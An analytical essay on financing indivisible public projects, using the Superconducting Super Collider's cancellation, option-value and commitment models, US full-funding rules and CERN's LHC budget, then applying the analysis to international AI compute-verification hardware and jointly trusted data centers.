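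In *Super Boondoggle*, a Cato Institute paper, Jeffreys (1992) argued that supporters had never shown that the collider's scientific value exceeded its cost or the value of competing projects. He also wanted them to show that its by-products would be worth more than those of an equal private investment in research, which is the right comparison. He noted that private companies had shown almost no interest in paying, but this is weaker evidence against the collider. As he acknowledged when setting out the supporters' case, a company can't charge for knowledge that anyone may use, so it has little reason to pay for a collider even if the public would gain a great deal.

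The strength of Anderson's and Krumhansl's argument depends on where the savings would have gone. Suppose a dollar of research money in other fields does $1.50 worth of good. A collider that takes $9 billion from those fields then has to be worth $13.5 billion. If the money would otherwise have reduced the deficit, the collider has to be worth only about $9 billion. The 1990 spending caps gave physicists reason to fear that the collider would crowd out their funding, but nothing obliged Congress to give them the money if it cancelled the collider. Kevles notes that in 1993 Congress kept up substantial funding for many areas of basic physics and approved several new initiatives in high-energy research.

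Neither side produced a credible figure for the benefit. The $9 billion came to about $35 for each of roughly 260 million Americans. Reasonable people could differ on whether knowledge about the origin of mass was worth that much to the public, and no engineering review could have settled the question.

### The right to stop

Yearly funding let Congress change its mind as it learned more. Economists call this an option to abandon, and it can justify starting a project that would otherwise lose money. Pindyck worked out the value of this option when a project's cost is uncertain in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, a 1992 paper published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 1993.

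In his simplest example, a company spends $1, which has a 50 percent chance of finishing the project. Otherwise, the project needs another $4. A finished project pays $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so a company that commits to finishing loses 20 cents on average. A company that can stop will refuse to spend the $4. It pays $1 for a 50 percent chance of $2.80 and gains 40 cents on average.

This example involves what Pindyck calls technical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how much work a project will take. The company learns the answer only by building. He shows that it should then be willing to continue even when the expected cost to complete is somewhat above the value of the finished project. If *V* is that value, and there is no discounting, the highest acceptable cost to complete is

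*K\** = (1 + *β*²/2) *V*

where *β* measures the uncertainty. When the standard deviation of the cost is half its expected value, *β* is about 0.63, and *K\** is about 20 percent above *V*. When the standard deviation is a quarter of the expected value, *K\** is only about 6 percent above it.

Much of the collider's uncertainty was of this sort, because mass production of the magnets had not begun. If the finished machine was worth $9 billion, Pindyck's rule would have justified continuing at an expected cost to complete of up to $10.8 billion under the higher level of uncertainty, or about $9.5 billion under the lower one. The option value therefore favored continuing for a while, but only modestly.

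Uncertainty about prices and regulations has the opposite effect. A company can learn about those without building anything, so it may do better to wait. Pindyck applied this to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, when regulators were changing the rules unpredictably. A kilowatt of finished capacity was worth about $2,000 and was expected to cost $1,435, yet waiting was better than building in most of his cases. With the highest uncertainty he considered, companies would have been right to stop building plants that were already 40 percent complete.

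That result assumes that a company can stop without cost and resume later. Congress could not have done this with the collider, because the staff would have left and the tunnel would have decayed. Since a pause would have been close to a cancellation, Congress had more reason to be careful about stopping than a utility with a half-built plant does.

Pindyck also cites work by MacKie-Mason showing that projects get abandoned too often when investors pay for them but better-informed managers with conflicting interests decide whether to continue. In the collider's case, Congress was the investor and also held the power to stop. But it too knew less than the project's managers, and members who could not trust the cost reports had reason to assume the worst.

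### Discipline on bad projects

The threat of stopping can also do some good before a project begins. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, consider a lender who cannot tell good proposals from poor ones. A good project needs one unit of money and finishes in one period, while a poor one needs two units and two periods.

Suppose a poor project costs two units and eventually returns 1.5. A lender who knew this at the start would refuse it. But after the lender has spent the first unit, spending the second brings back 1.5, so a lender who correctly ignores sunk costs will continue. People with poor projects can foresee this, and they apply for money because they benefit personally from any project that reaches completion. Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat whom Jeffreys quotes, made much the same complaint about the collider. He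 said Congress seemed to hear only that it was "too soon to tell and too late to stop".

In the model, splitting the money between two lenders can solve the problem. The original lender can improve a poor project's return by supervising it closely. If the second unit of money has to come from another lender, the original lender must give up part of the return, and the second lender cannot observe how good the supervision was. The original lender therefore supervises less. If the expected return on the second unit falls below one, nobody provides it, and people with poor projects stop applying.

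Yearly appropriations resemble this arrangement to some extent, since the Department of Energy had to persuade a new set of members every two years. But each Congress drew on the same Treasury and had access to the same reports, so Congress was closer to the model's single lender. The threat of cancellation also did not prevent the low estimate of $5.9 billion. The cancellation may have made sponsors of later projects more cautious, which would be a benefit of stopping even if Congress should have continued the collider.

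Dewatripont and Maskin found that this discipline can also discourage good long projects. They add a very profitable project that also takes two periods, and assume that the lender can't tell it from a poor one after the first. If lenders refuse to refinance anything unfinished, capable people choose quick projects with modest returns. This can happen even when nearly all applicants are capable. If the good long projects are profitable enough and most applicants are capable, a better outcome is also possible, in which capable people propose these projects and lenders finance them, but each side has to expect the other to do its part.

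An indivisible project is unfinished at every review until the last one. After several years of spending, Congress would have seen a partly dug tunnel and no physics results whether the collider was a good project or a bad one.

### Review against commitment

A single calculation can include both the benefit of being able to stop a project and the risk of stopping it wrongly. Suppose a government spends 2 on a project and then learns whether finishing it will cost another 4 or another 12, which are equally likely. The finished project is worth 9. In billions of dollars, these figures are roughly similar to the collider's, which would have needed about 4 more after the first 2 if the 1989 estimate had been right.

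| | If finishing costs 4 | If finishing costs 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to finishing | 9 − 2 − 4 = 3 | 9 − 2 − 12 = −5 | −1 |
| Keep the right to stop | Finish: 3 | Stop: −2 | 0.5 |

A government that commits to finishing the project loses 1 on average, so it should not start. If it can stop, it gains 0.5 on average and the project becomes worth trying. The right to stop is therefore worth 1.5.

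This assumes that the government stops only when it should. Suppose instead that politics kills a good project with probability *q*. The government then loses the 2 it has spent instead of gaining 3, so it is 5 worse off. Good projects turn up half the time, so the average gain falls to

0.5 − 2.5*q*

which reaches zero when *q* is 20 percent. Above that, the government does better not to start. Reviewing the project would still lose less than an unconditional commitment until *q* reached 60 percent, but both would lose money.

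Twenty percent is a less generous margin than it may sound, because *q* covers the whole life of the project. With 12 independent yearly votes, a 2 percent risk of a mistaken cancellation at each one adds up to about 22 percent. Cancellations in later years would also waste more than 2.

The margin narrows as the project becomes more valuable. The next table uses the same costs, under the assumption that any project worth finishing may be cancelled for political reasons.

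| Value when finished | Average gain with commitment | Average gain with review | Review is the best choice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | 0.5 − 2.5*q* | *q* is below 20 percent |
| 11 | 1 | 1.5 − 3.5*q* | *q* is below 14 percent |
| 13 | 3 | 3 − 5*q* | Never |

If the project is worth 13, the government should finish it whatever it learns about the cost, so a review can only do harm.

The government can also make the opposite mistake and continue a bad project for political reasons. It then loses 5 instead of 2. If a bad project is continued with probability *s*, the average gain from the original project falls to 0.5 − 2.5*q* − 1.5*s*. With *q* at 10 percent and *s* at 20 percent, the average gain becomes a loss of 0.05. A mistaken cancellation does more damage in this example than a mistaken continuation, but a government that rarely stops projects can also lose the value of being able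 to stop them.

### What kind of cancellation it was

The 1993 cancellation had many features of a justified stop. Congress had learned that the collider would cost nearly twice the 1989 estimate, and the end of the Cold War had weakened the case for it. Riordan notes that opponents could also ask why American physicists did not join CERN's planned machine and save billions. If CERN built that machine, the collider's benefit would therefore be only what it added beyond CERN's machine.

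But the funding schedule itself caused some of the bad news. GAO's figures imply that finishing the collider would have cost about $7.5 billion without the stretch-out, instead of $9 billion to $10 billion, though other overruns might have raised both figures. Anyone who valued the collider at less than $7.5 billion should have wanted to stop on either schedule, and anyone who valued it at well over $10 billion should have wanted to finish. Someone who valued it at $8.5 billion should have wanted to finish only on the faster schedule. On that view, the slow schedule was the mistake, and by October the House may have been right to refuse it.

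The House also acted without waiting for the new baseline, due the following spring. Waiting six more months would have cost about $320 million at the requested funding rate. That would have been worthwhile if the new figures had at least a one-in-five chance of revealing a net benefit of $1.6 billion. Members had some reason to doubt that the figures would reveal such a benefit, because the Department had told the laboratory to assume it would get all the money it needed after 1998.

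On balance, stopping was defensible given how Congress paid for the project. After two hostile votes in the House, a 90 percent chance of approval in each later year would have been an optimistic forecast. At those odds, with nine payments of $1 billion, the collider had to be worth about $14 billion to justify another year's funding. With a firm commitment to finish, $9 billion would have been enough. A collider worth between those amounts would have been a good project, but too risky to continue under yearly funding.

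To decide whether the collider was in that range, one would need a reliable estimate of the cost to complete it at a rate of funding Congress would actually maintain, including evidence that a factory could produce thousands of working magnets. One would also need to judge how likely CERN was to build its own machine and how much of the physics that machine could do. That judgment cannot rest on the LHC's later discovery of the Higgs, because members of Congress could not have known about it in 1993. Most importantly, one would need to decide how much the physics was worth, and Weinberg and Anderson could have disagreed about the vote for that reason even if they had agreed on every cost figure.

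## Ways to fund an indivisible project, and their record

A firm commitment to finish would have made the collider easier to justify in 1993. Governments can make such a commitment in several ways, which differ in how much the funder promises at the start and in what it takes to stop the project later.

| Method | Promise at the start | What it takes to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly increments | One year's work | Omitting the next installment |
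| Full funding | The whole cost | A law taking the money back |
| Funding by useful segment | The whole cost of one usable part | A law during a segment; nothing between segments |
| Advance appropriations | The whole cost, released year by year | A law repealing the later amounts |
| Multi-year contract | Several years of purchases, paid for yearly | Paying a cancellation charge |
| Revolving capital fund | The whole cost, which the agency repays over many years | A law taking back unspent money |
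| Treaty contributions | A share of a common budget, with no end date | A vote of the members, or withdrawal |

### The American rule

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, instructs agencies through Circular A-11. The circular's appendix on capital assets, *Principles of Budgeting for Capital Asset Acquisitions* (2025), bars an agency from committing money to a project until it has an appropriation large enough to finish it. If the project divides into useful segments, the appropriation need only cover one segment, but that segment's benefits must exceed its costs even if no others are funded.

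Funding in segments works well for a road. But the smallest collider that could have done new physics needed about 85 percent of the planned spending, so the rule would have required nearly all the money up front.

The rule does not require an agency to finish every project it starts. OMB suggests that senior managers review whether to change or end a project that achieves less than 90 percent of its cost, schedule or performance goals. OMB also wants agencies to pay separately for planning, including engineering studies and prototypes, before they ask for money to build.

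The circular governs what the administration requests, but Congress can still appropriate less. The rule is much older than the 2025 edition. According to GAO's *Application of the Full-Funding Concept* (1978), Circular A-11 already called for full funding of all major procurement and construction, and the lack of full funding had delayed water projects and raised their cost. Congress approved the first installment of the collider's construction money in 1989.

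GAO's *Budget Issues* (2001) shows that civilian agencies seldom followed the rule. The auditors examined about 700 projects and sorted those already under way by how Congress was paying for them.

| Funding | Total cost | Still needed after fiscal 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | $76.8 billion | $45.3 billion |
| High technology, also incremental | $77.9 billion | $30.9 billion |
| Full | $20.9 billion | $7.7 billion |

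The incremental and high-technology projects together cost $154.7 billion, and Congress had yet to provide $76.2 billion of that. Fully funded projects made up 12 percent of the total by value. The figures are rough, because GAO relied on budget documents it had not verified and often had to judge which category a project belonged in. The real amount outstanding was higher, since some agencies had not worked out their later costs.

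Congress funded even cheap indivisible projects in installments. The Army Corps of Engineers was replacing a bridge at Great Bridge, Virginia, for $24 million, and a partly built bridge can't carry traffic. Congress had provided $7.6 million by the end of fiscal 2000, the Corps was requesting $8.5 million for 2001, and it would need another $7.9 million after that.

GAO accepts incremental funding for high-technology projects because their costs are hard to predict and the money already spent produces knowledge even if the project stops. The collider fits this exception only in part. Its magnet research produced useful knowledge, but its tunnel was ordinary construction and gave physicists no new knowledge. A project can be both uncertain and indivisible, and GAO's reasoning addresses only the uncertainty.

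### Navy ships

Since the 1950s, Congress has held military procurement to a stricter rule, requiring the Defense Department to have the full price of a weapon before signing a contract to build it. Before then, the department could start a weapon with one installment and without stating the total. *Defense Procurement*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service report, describes two general exceptions, which let the department buy parts with long production times in advance and buy components in bulk for programs with approved multi-year contracts.

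Congress went further for some Navy ships, which are expensive enough to distort a single year's shipbuilding budget. It paid for the amphibious assault ship LHD-8 in increments through fiscal 2006. For the aircraft carrier CVN-78, priced at $10.5 billion, it provided 35 percent in advance between fiscal 2001 and 2007, and the administration proposed splitting the rest between 2008 and 2009. The policy did not apply to cargo ships that the department bought through a separate revolving fund. In fiscal 1995 Congress provided $546 million, ostensibly for two of these ships, and the department used it to pay for parts of 16.

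In its 2001 report, GAO tested whether installments would let the Navy buy more ships. It took a plan for 37 ships costing $44.4 billion over six years and spread each ship's cost over three years. The Navy would have needed much less money in the first year, but from the second year on it would have spent between half and three-quarters of its annual budget finishing ships it had already begun.

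GAO then assumed that the Navy used the freed money to start 13 more ships. The Navy needed $6 billion less in the first year, a one-time saving, but about $8 billion more over the next five years, and still had another $10.8 billion to pay afterward. GAO also assumed that no ship would go over budget.

Defense and OMB officials told GAO that programs funded in increments are also more likely to have their funding reduced for a year. The Energy Department's experience supports this. One of its projects received only about 60 percent of the $155 million it expected in its first three years. Officials blamed the shortfall for a three-year delay and an increase in cost from $236 million to $313 million. Two other projects received 40 and 43 percent of their planned funding, and both finished over budget and years late. The collider fared better, receiving 83 percent of what the President requested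 for fiscal 1990 through 1993.

The Congressional Research Service also lists arguments for increments. Increments keep one very expensive ship from displacing other programs, and they leave a later Congress free to stop a weapon the country no longer needs. They also allow for uncertainty in the cost of a ship that takes several years to build.

### The price of paying up front

Full funding puts a project's entire cost into one year's budget, where it competes with everything else under the same spending limits. Fully funding the collider in 1989 would have taken about 26 times the $225 million Congress approved, so Congress would have had to cut other programs deeply or raise the limits.

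Large projects tend to lose this competition. OMB officials said that operating costs "crowded out" big building projects in the yearly budget process, according to GAO's *Capital Fund Proposal* (2021). An agency has to pay salaries this year, but it can put off a new building. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgeting for Federal Investment* says that recording the whole cost at the start can make an investment look expensive, but that nobody knows how large any resulting bias is.

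An agency that cannot get the full sum at once may choose a worse way to pay. In 1998 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, proposed building a $294 million headquarters for the Department of Transportation. Congress told it to lease one instead. The agency paid $753 million in rent from 2006 to 2020 and then bought the building for $768 million. GAO estimated that upfront funding might have saved up to $1.2 billion.

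That estimate compares dollars from different decades, and the proposed building could have run over budget. Discounting the rent and the purchase price to 1998 at 5 percent a year reduces their total to roughly $630 million. The lease still cost about twice as much as the proposed building, but the saving shrinks to around $340 million.

Breaking a project into phases does not always help either. In 2009 the same agency expected to finish expanding the border crossing at Calexico, California, in 2014 for $275 million. It later split the work into two phases. OMB officials attributed this to the difficulty of getting enough money up front, while the agency's budget documents cited the need to acquire the site and limit disruption at the crossing. Congress provided nothing in fiscal 2011, 2017 or 2021, although the agency requested money each time. By 2021 the agency hoped to finish in 2026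 for $413 million, including additions to the plan.

Auditors can measure what happens when a project runs short of money after it starts, but not what is lost when a good project never starts because Congress cannot find the full sum. GAO's evidence therefore probably understates the harm of insisting on full funding.

### Spreading the cost without a yearly vote

Advance appropriations avoid the one-year spike. Congress approves the whole cost in one law, but each part becomes available, and counts against the budget, in a later year. To build a penitentiary in the West, the Bureau of Prisons requested $12 million for site planning in fiscal 2001 and an advance appropriation of $147 million for design and construction in 2002.

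For the collider, one law could have provided the 1991 baseline's amount for each year through 1999, and opponents would have needed another law to cancel the funding. OMB accepts this as full funding but prefers a regular appropriation. It objects that only the first year's amount competes with other spending when Congress decides, so the project looks cheaper than it is. The later amounts also leave less room for other programs in the years when they count against the budget.

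With a multi-year contract, the government orders several years of production at once but pays for it year by year. The manufacturer can plan its workforce and buy materials in bulk. If the government stops early, it owes a cancellation charge. Such a contract might have suited the collider's 8,500 dipole magnets, once engineers had proved that a factory could make them.

The cancellation charge deters cancellation only to the extent that it reduces the savings. With $9 billion left to spend on the collider, a $500 million charge would not have persuaded many opponents, and it would have made a justified cancellation more expensive. A multi-year contract also leaves the project indivisible, because half an order of magnets would have been of little use.

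A revolving capital fund lends an agency the full price of a project, and the agency repays it over many years. In 2018 OMB proposed a $10 billion fund for federal buildings and other property projects costing at least $250 million. An agency would make the first of 15 yearly payments and then receive the whole sum, so a $250 million building would cost it about $17 million a year. Money from the fund would not count against annual spending limits. Congress had not enacted the proposal when GAO reported on it in September 2021.

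Spread over 15 years in the same way, the collider's 1991 baseline of $8.25 billion comes to $550 million a year, close to the $517 million that Congress provided for fiscal 1993. Congress would have voted on similar amounts every year, but a refusal would have left the fund short of money instead of leaving the ring unfinished. The weakness is that a single collider would have used up most of a $10 billion fund.

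OMB also encourages agencies to pool their capital projects in one account, so that a spending peak in one project coincides with a lull in another. This doesn't work for a single very large project either. A more thorough change would be a capital budget, which records the cost of an asset gradually as it wears out. CBO warns that this would reduce Congress's control over spending and allow lawmakers to make projects look cheap by assuming that assets wear out slowly.

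### Whether Congress would have bought the collider whole

Congress would almost certainly have refused to provide $5.9 billion up front in 1989, since a year earlier it had turned down even the first year's construction money. A refusal would have left physicists without a collider, as the cancellation later did, but it would have saved most of the $2 billion spent. Supporters could still reasonably have preferred installments at the time, because an underfunded start gave them some chance of a collider.

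Full funding might have helped mainly by encouraging a more realistic first estimate, since $5.9 billion would have covered only about 70 percent of the 1991 baseline. But it would not have guaranteed an accurate one. GAO notes that fully funded ships also regularly go over budget.

Separate funding for planning might have done more good than full funding alone. From fiscal 1988 through 1991, Congress provided about $370 million for the collider's research, development and staff, excluding construction. By the end of that period the Department had a detailed baseline, and in 1992 the laboratory ran a string of full-length magnets. If Congress had paid only for this work at first, it could have decided whether to buy an $8.25 billion machine in 1992, after the magnets had been tested but before any tunnel had been dug.

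The House voted against the collider that June even with construction under way, so it would probably have refused. The country would then have lost a few hundred million dollars instead of $2 billion. Physicists might also have proposed a smaller ring, since nobody would have begun digging the large one. However, planning first would have delayed construction by about two years, and some engineers would have had to wait or find other work.

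### Partners who pay in turn

None of these single-government methods solves the problem of Japan and Congress each waiting for the other. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) analyze a game in which two partners take turns paying toward a project until it is complete. Neither partner can commit to future payments or recover past ones. Admati and Perry show that some projects worth more than they cost may never be completed.

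To see why with a simplified version, suppose a finished project is worth $6 billion to each of two governments, and that each values a payment or benefit 10 percent less if it comes one turn later. The reasoning works backward from the last payment.

1. When little remains to be paid, the government whose turn it is can finish the project and gain $6 billion minus the remaining cost. If it waits for its partner to finish, it gains 0.9 × $6 billion, or $5.4 billion. It will therefore pay at most $0.6 billion to finish.
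2. When more remains, a government can pay enough to bring the remaining cost down to $0.6 billion and let its partner finish. That is worth $5.4 billion minus the payment. If it waits, its partner will make this payment and leave it to finish two turns from now, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × $5.4 billion, or $4.37 billion. It will therefore pay at most $1.03 billion.
3. The same comparison limits the payment before that to $0.83 billion, the one before that to $0.67 billion, and so on.

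If *V* is the project's value to each partner and *d* is the value of a dollar one turn later, the largest possible payments, counting backward, are

*V*(1 − *d*), *V d*(1 − *d*²), *V d*³(1 − *d*²), …

However many turns there are, these payments add up to no more than *V*. So the two governments will finish a project that costs less than $6 billion, which either would have been willing to build alone, but they will not start one that costs $8 billion, even though it is worth $12 billion to them together. Neither will make the early payments that an expensive project needs, because paying does not oblige the other to pay its share.

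Projects close to the limit also take a long time. In this example, a $4 billion project needs six payments and a $5 billion project needs ten. Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2023), in *Collaboration Between and Within Groups*, find a similar pattern in a model with groups of contributors, where the expected delay grows more than proportionally with the size of the project and some worthwhile projects stay unfinished even when the contributors are extremely patient.

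Admati and Perry also describe a remedy they call a subscription game, in which partners pledge money but pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. Each government can then safely pledge $4 billion toward the $8 billion project, and each gains $2 billion. Admati and Perry show that the outcome is efficient.

The Department of Energy started construction when almost none of the $1.7 billion it expected from abroad had been pledged. Under a subscription, Japan could have promised $1 billion on the condition that Congress committed its own share. If too few pledges had come in, the project would have stopped before anyone dug a tunnel.

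A subscription works best when the partners know the cost. If the cost rises after they have paid, they have to decide who will pay the increase. CERN's members faced this problem with the Large Hadron Collider.

### How CERN paid for the LHC

CERN's member states pay yearly contributions under the treaty that founded the laboratory, roughly in proportion to their national incomes. The money supports all of CERN, so a government that wanted to stop paying for the LHC would have had to persuade CERN's governing council or leave the laboratory.

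CERN still adopts a budget every year, but within a longer plan. Its *Final 2019 Budget* (2019) followed a plan for 2019 to 2023, with an outlook to 2028, and applied a price adjustment of 1.83 percent to members' contributions.

CERN's members attached strict financial conditions when they approved the LHC in December 1994. *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà 1995) reports that they froze their contributions for three years and then allowed increases of only 1 percent a year for inflation. France and Switzerland, the host countries, would add about 200 million Swiss francs. Later financial decisions would need the support of a majority of members that together paid at least 70 percent of the budget. CERN expected to reduce its staff from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years.

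A nearly frozen budget posed the same danger as a level cap in Texas, since inflation would reduce what the money could buy. CERN had more room to adapt than the Texas project had. It could cut other research, and if other countries contributed too little, it could build the machine in two stages and reach full energy in 2008 instead of 2004.

CERN needed that flexibility in 2001, when it disclosed that the LHC would cost 850 million francs more than the original 2.6 billion, according to Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002). The overrun equaled about 80 percent of the laboratory's yearly budget.

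On 14 December 2001, the council approved a budget of 1,060 million francs for 2002 but froze 5 percent of it until the managers presented a plan (CERN 2001). It also appointed an external committee to review the project and approved the contract for the LHC's dipole magnets, the last major contract for the accelerator. The members therefore withheld a small part of the money to force changes while the project continued.

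In June 2002, after the committee had found the project technically sound, the council discussed a plan to shift 500 million francs from other activities to the LHC. The plan made finishing the machine the laboratory's "all-out priority" until 2007, according to CERN (2002). The savings were to come over eight years from running an older accelerator for less time, offering fewer fellowships to visiting scientists and doing less research on future accelerators, among other cuts.

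CERN covered the rest of the overrun by paying later. It moved the final payment from 2008 to 2010, and Switzerland advanced 90 million francs of its future contributions. Problems with magnet production had already delayed the LHC's start from 2005 to 2007. In December 2002 the European Investment Bank lent €300 million for the last phase of construction. The council had foreseen a loan when it approved the LHC in 1996, according to CERN (2002). Times Higher Education's *Loan rescues Cern* (2002) reported that CERN also sought short-term loans from commercial banks.

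CERN could borrow during the expensive construction years and repay the loan later from an ordinary budget, because its members' contributions would continue after construction ended. The Department of Energy could not borrow against appropriations that Congress had not made.

The rest of the laboratory bore much of the cost. About 1,200 staff members demonstrated during the council's meeting in March 2002. Alvaro De Rújula, a CERN theorist, told Physics Today that turning a successful laboratory into "a mere accelerator-building company" could endanger the future of the field. The Texas laboratory could not have covered an overrun this way because the collider was its only project.

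Treaty contributions also did not produce an accurate first estimate for the LHC. Robert Aymar, who led the external review, traced the problem to a 9.3 percent budget cut that accompanied the LHC's approval. He said nobody had realistically taken into account what a smaller staff and budget would mean for such a complex machine. A low estimate had helped the Super Collider win its first vote, whereas CERN's members had cut the budget but left the work the same.

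Members can also bargain their contributions down. Turney reported in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that Britain had earlier pressed for a review of CERN in the hope of saving money. In September 2010, six months after the LHC's first high-energy collisions, the council cut contributions by 135 million francs over five years, according to *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010). CERN protected the LHC and slowed its other programs.

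## Which AI safety and verification investments are indivisible

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

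*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, supports the letter's request and describes it as preparation for coordinating later. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Governments would pay for tools they might never use, and some of them, like the collider, may do very little until they are finished.

### What the Institute for Progress recommends

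The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's argument in a report with 23 recommendations. It found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

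The institute proposes that governments and companies agree in advance on which kinds of automated research are too risky. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to deploying existing AI. Rival countries would accept such limits only if each could check the other's compliance. With today's methods, that would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers, so "pacing" research could in practice mean pausing it.

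Six of the recommendations therefore concern AI verification, the technical and institutional means of checking that the parties to an agreement comply. The institute wants a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The consortium would provide test hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. Two research agencies would fund verification research, and intelligence agencies would monitor foreign computing power. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

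The report gives few prices. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-sized system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, based on an earlier proposal for a staff of 184.

The institute chose measures that would cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the dangers never appear. That test is sensible, but it doesn't cover what happens if funding stops halfway. An unfinished verification system could be worthless even if it is badly needed.

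The size of a budget also does not show whether an investment is indivisible. If CAISI had 184 employees and lost half of them, it could still test perhaps half as many models. The bridge at Great Bridge, Virginia, was indivisible, though it cost less than a third of CAISI's proposed yearly budget.

### Verification hardware across data centers

The most detailed verification proposal comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how one country could show another that its data centers follow agreed rules without revealing its secrets. The process would work roughly as follows:

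1. Hardware in the inspected country's data centers produces a "cryptographic commitment" for the data it processes. This is a short string calculated from the data. It does not reveal the data, but anyone who later has the data can check that the two match.
2. The inspecting country receives the commitments, while the inspected country keeps the data.
3. The inspected country later sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data center. Computers there compare it with the commitments, which prevents the country from substituting a harmless record.
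4. Software in the neutral center tests whether the work followed the rules. Both countries learn the result, and the center deletes the data.

One of two possible sources of the commitments is confidential computing, which can prove what software a chip is running while keeping the data private. Some leading AI chips already have this feature, so countries could start using it quickly, but a capable government might find a way around it. NVIDIA did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

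The other source would be purpose-built devices in the network equipment that connects the chips. These would not need the most advanced manufacturing, so both countries could examine them closely or make them together. Harack and colleagues think this hardware could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Adding features to the AI chips themselves would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and data centers would have to replace the old ones.

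The system would also need inspectors from both countries to examine the hardware around the devices and then monitor it continuously, since a hidden cable could carry data past a device. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could cover a few key data centers in about a year, and that wider, more robust coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. They do not estimate the cost.

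Timing matters more for a verification system than it did for the collider. The collider could have opened three years late and still found the same particles, but a verification system could arrive after governments needed it. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, and a three-year program starting in late 2026 would not finish until late 2029. The institute also cites a simple forecast by METR, a research organization, that would leave more time, with AI handling over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

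### How many data centers the hardware must cover

A country that wanted to cheat would use the data centers without devices. Suppose it moves all its forbidden work there and can split the work between sites without losing efficiency. If the devices cover a share *c* of its computing power, the work takes 1/(1 − *c*) times as long as it would with all its computing power.

| Share of computing power covered | Time the forbidden work takes |
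|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times as long |
| 80 percent | 5 times as long |
| 90 percent | 10 times as long |
| 99 percent | 100 times as long |

Covering the first half of the computing power only doubles the time the work takes. Raising coverage from 90 to 99 percent makes the work another ten times slower. Most of the benefit therefore comes near the end, as with the collider, but it rises gradually instead of jumping. This assumes that work can be split easily, a pessimistic assumption that Harack and colleagues also make. Under this assumption, small data centers matter as well as large ones.

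Partial coverage also loses value over time. The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, so developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a year of progress would cancel the tenfold delay from covering 90 percent.

The political benefit is harder to divide. If a government will sign an agreement only when it is confident of catching violations, coverage that leaves it unconvinced produces no agreement. It also needs to know that its rival has no secret data centers, which the devices cannot reveal. Satellite images, records of chip sales and information about electricity use can help, and every hidden site that an intelligence agency finds is useful even if it misses others.

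Negotiators could lower the threshold by agreeing to less at first. Harack and colleagues suggest exempting a limited number of sites initially, or letting countries reveal their data after a long delay that shortens as trust grows. An agreement could also cover only the training of new models, not their everyday use. The few key data centers in the one-year program might then be a useful segment, if they held most of the computing power that mattered.

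The hardware could also be useful without a treaty. AI companies might use it to show one another that they were not training models on dangerous virology data, for example. A domestic regulator could use it to check compliance without seeing business secrets. Still, its main purpose is to support an agreement between rivals, and for that it is probably indivisible, though with a lower threshold than the collider's.

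### A data center that both sides trust

The neutral data center in step 3 is the part most like a collider. Harack and colleagues call it a "neutral mutually verified data center", and both versions of their scheme depend on it. The two countries would build, guard and monitor it together, preferably in a third country. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to erase or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

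The center is useful only if its computers work and both countries trust it. If inspectors have checked every server but not the network switches, the inspected country has good reason not to send its military secrets there, and the other country would doubt the results. An existing building might be quicker to adapt than a new one, but inspecting all of it could use up some of the time saved.

Construction could plausibly begin now. The main obstacle is a set of security problems that have no publicly known robust solution and that joint inspection makes harder. Harack and colleagues say it isn't yet clear that anyone can build such a center, and they regard the question as crucial to the future of AI verification. Early spending on prototypes and attempted break-ins, before anyone pays for the full building, could therefore be worthwhile even if it only showed that the idea would fail.

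Money spent on an abandoned center would also be easier to recover than money spent on the collider, though a half-built center would still verify nothing. The collider's tunnel in Texas had almost no other use. AI servers can run ordinary work anywhere, although they lose value as better chips appear.

The devices and the center do not have to be ready at the same time. If the devices came first, the inspected country could store its data and submit it once the center opened, and the old commitments would still show whether the data was genuine. If the center came first, the countries could use it to run AI work under joint supervision. Delaying one part would therefore waste less than it would have in Texas, where a booster finished early would have had no main ring to feed.

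A better technique could also make some of this hardware unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement about its data is true without showing the data. Harack and colleagues think that major advances in applying such proofs to AI could transform verification, which is a reason for caution about committing early to one design.

The Institute for Progress's verifiable data center, a related but separate project, would test whether the verification components work together at an acceptable cost while running advanced AI. The institute expects this to take a series of pilots. Each pilot would have to work as a whole, but the program could stop after any of them without losing what the engineers had learned.

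### Secure facilities and formal proofs

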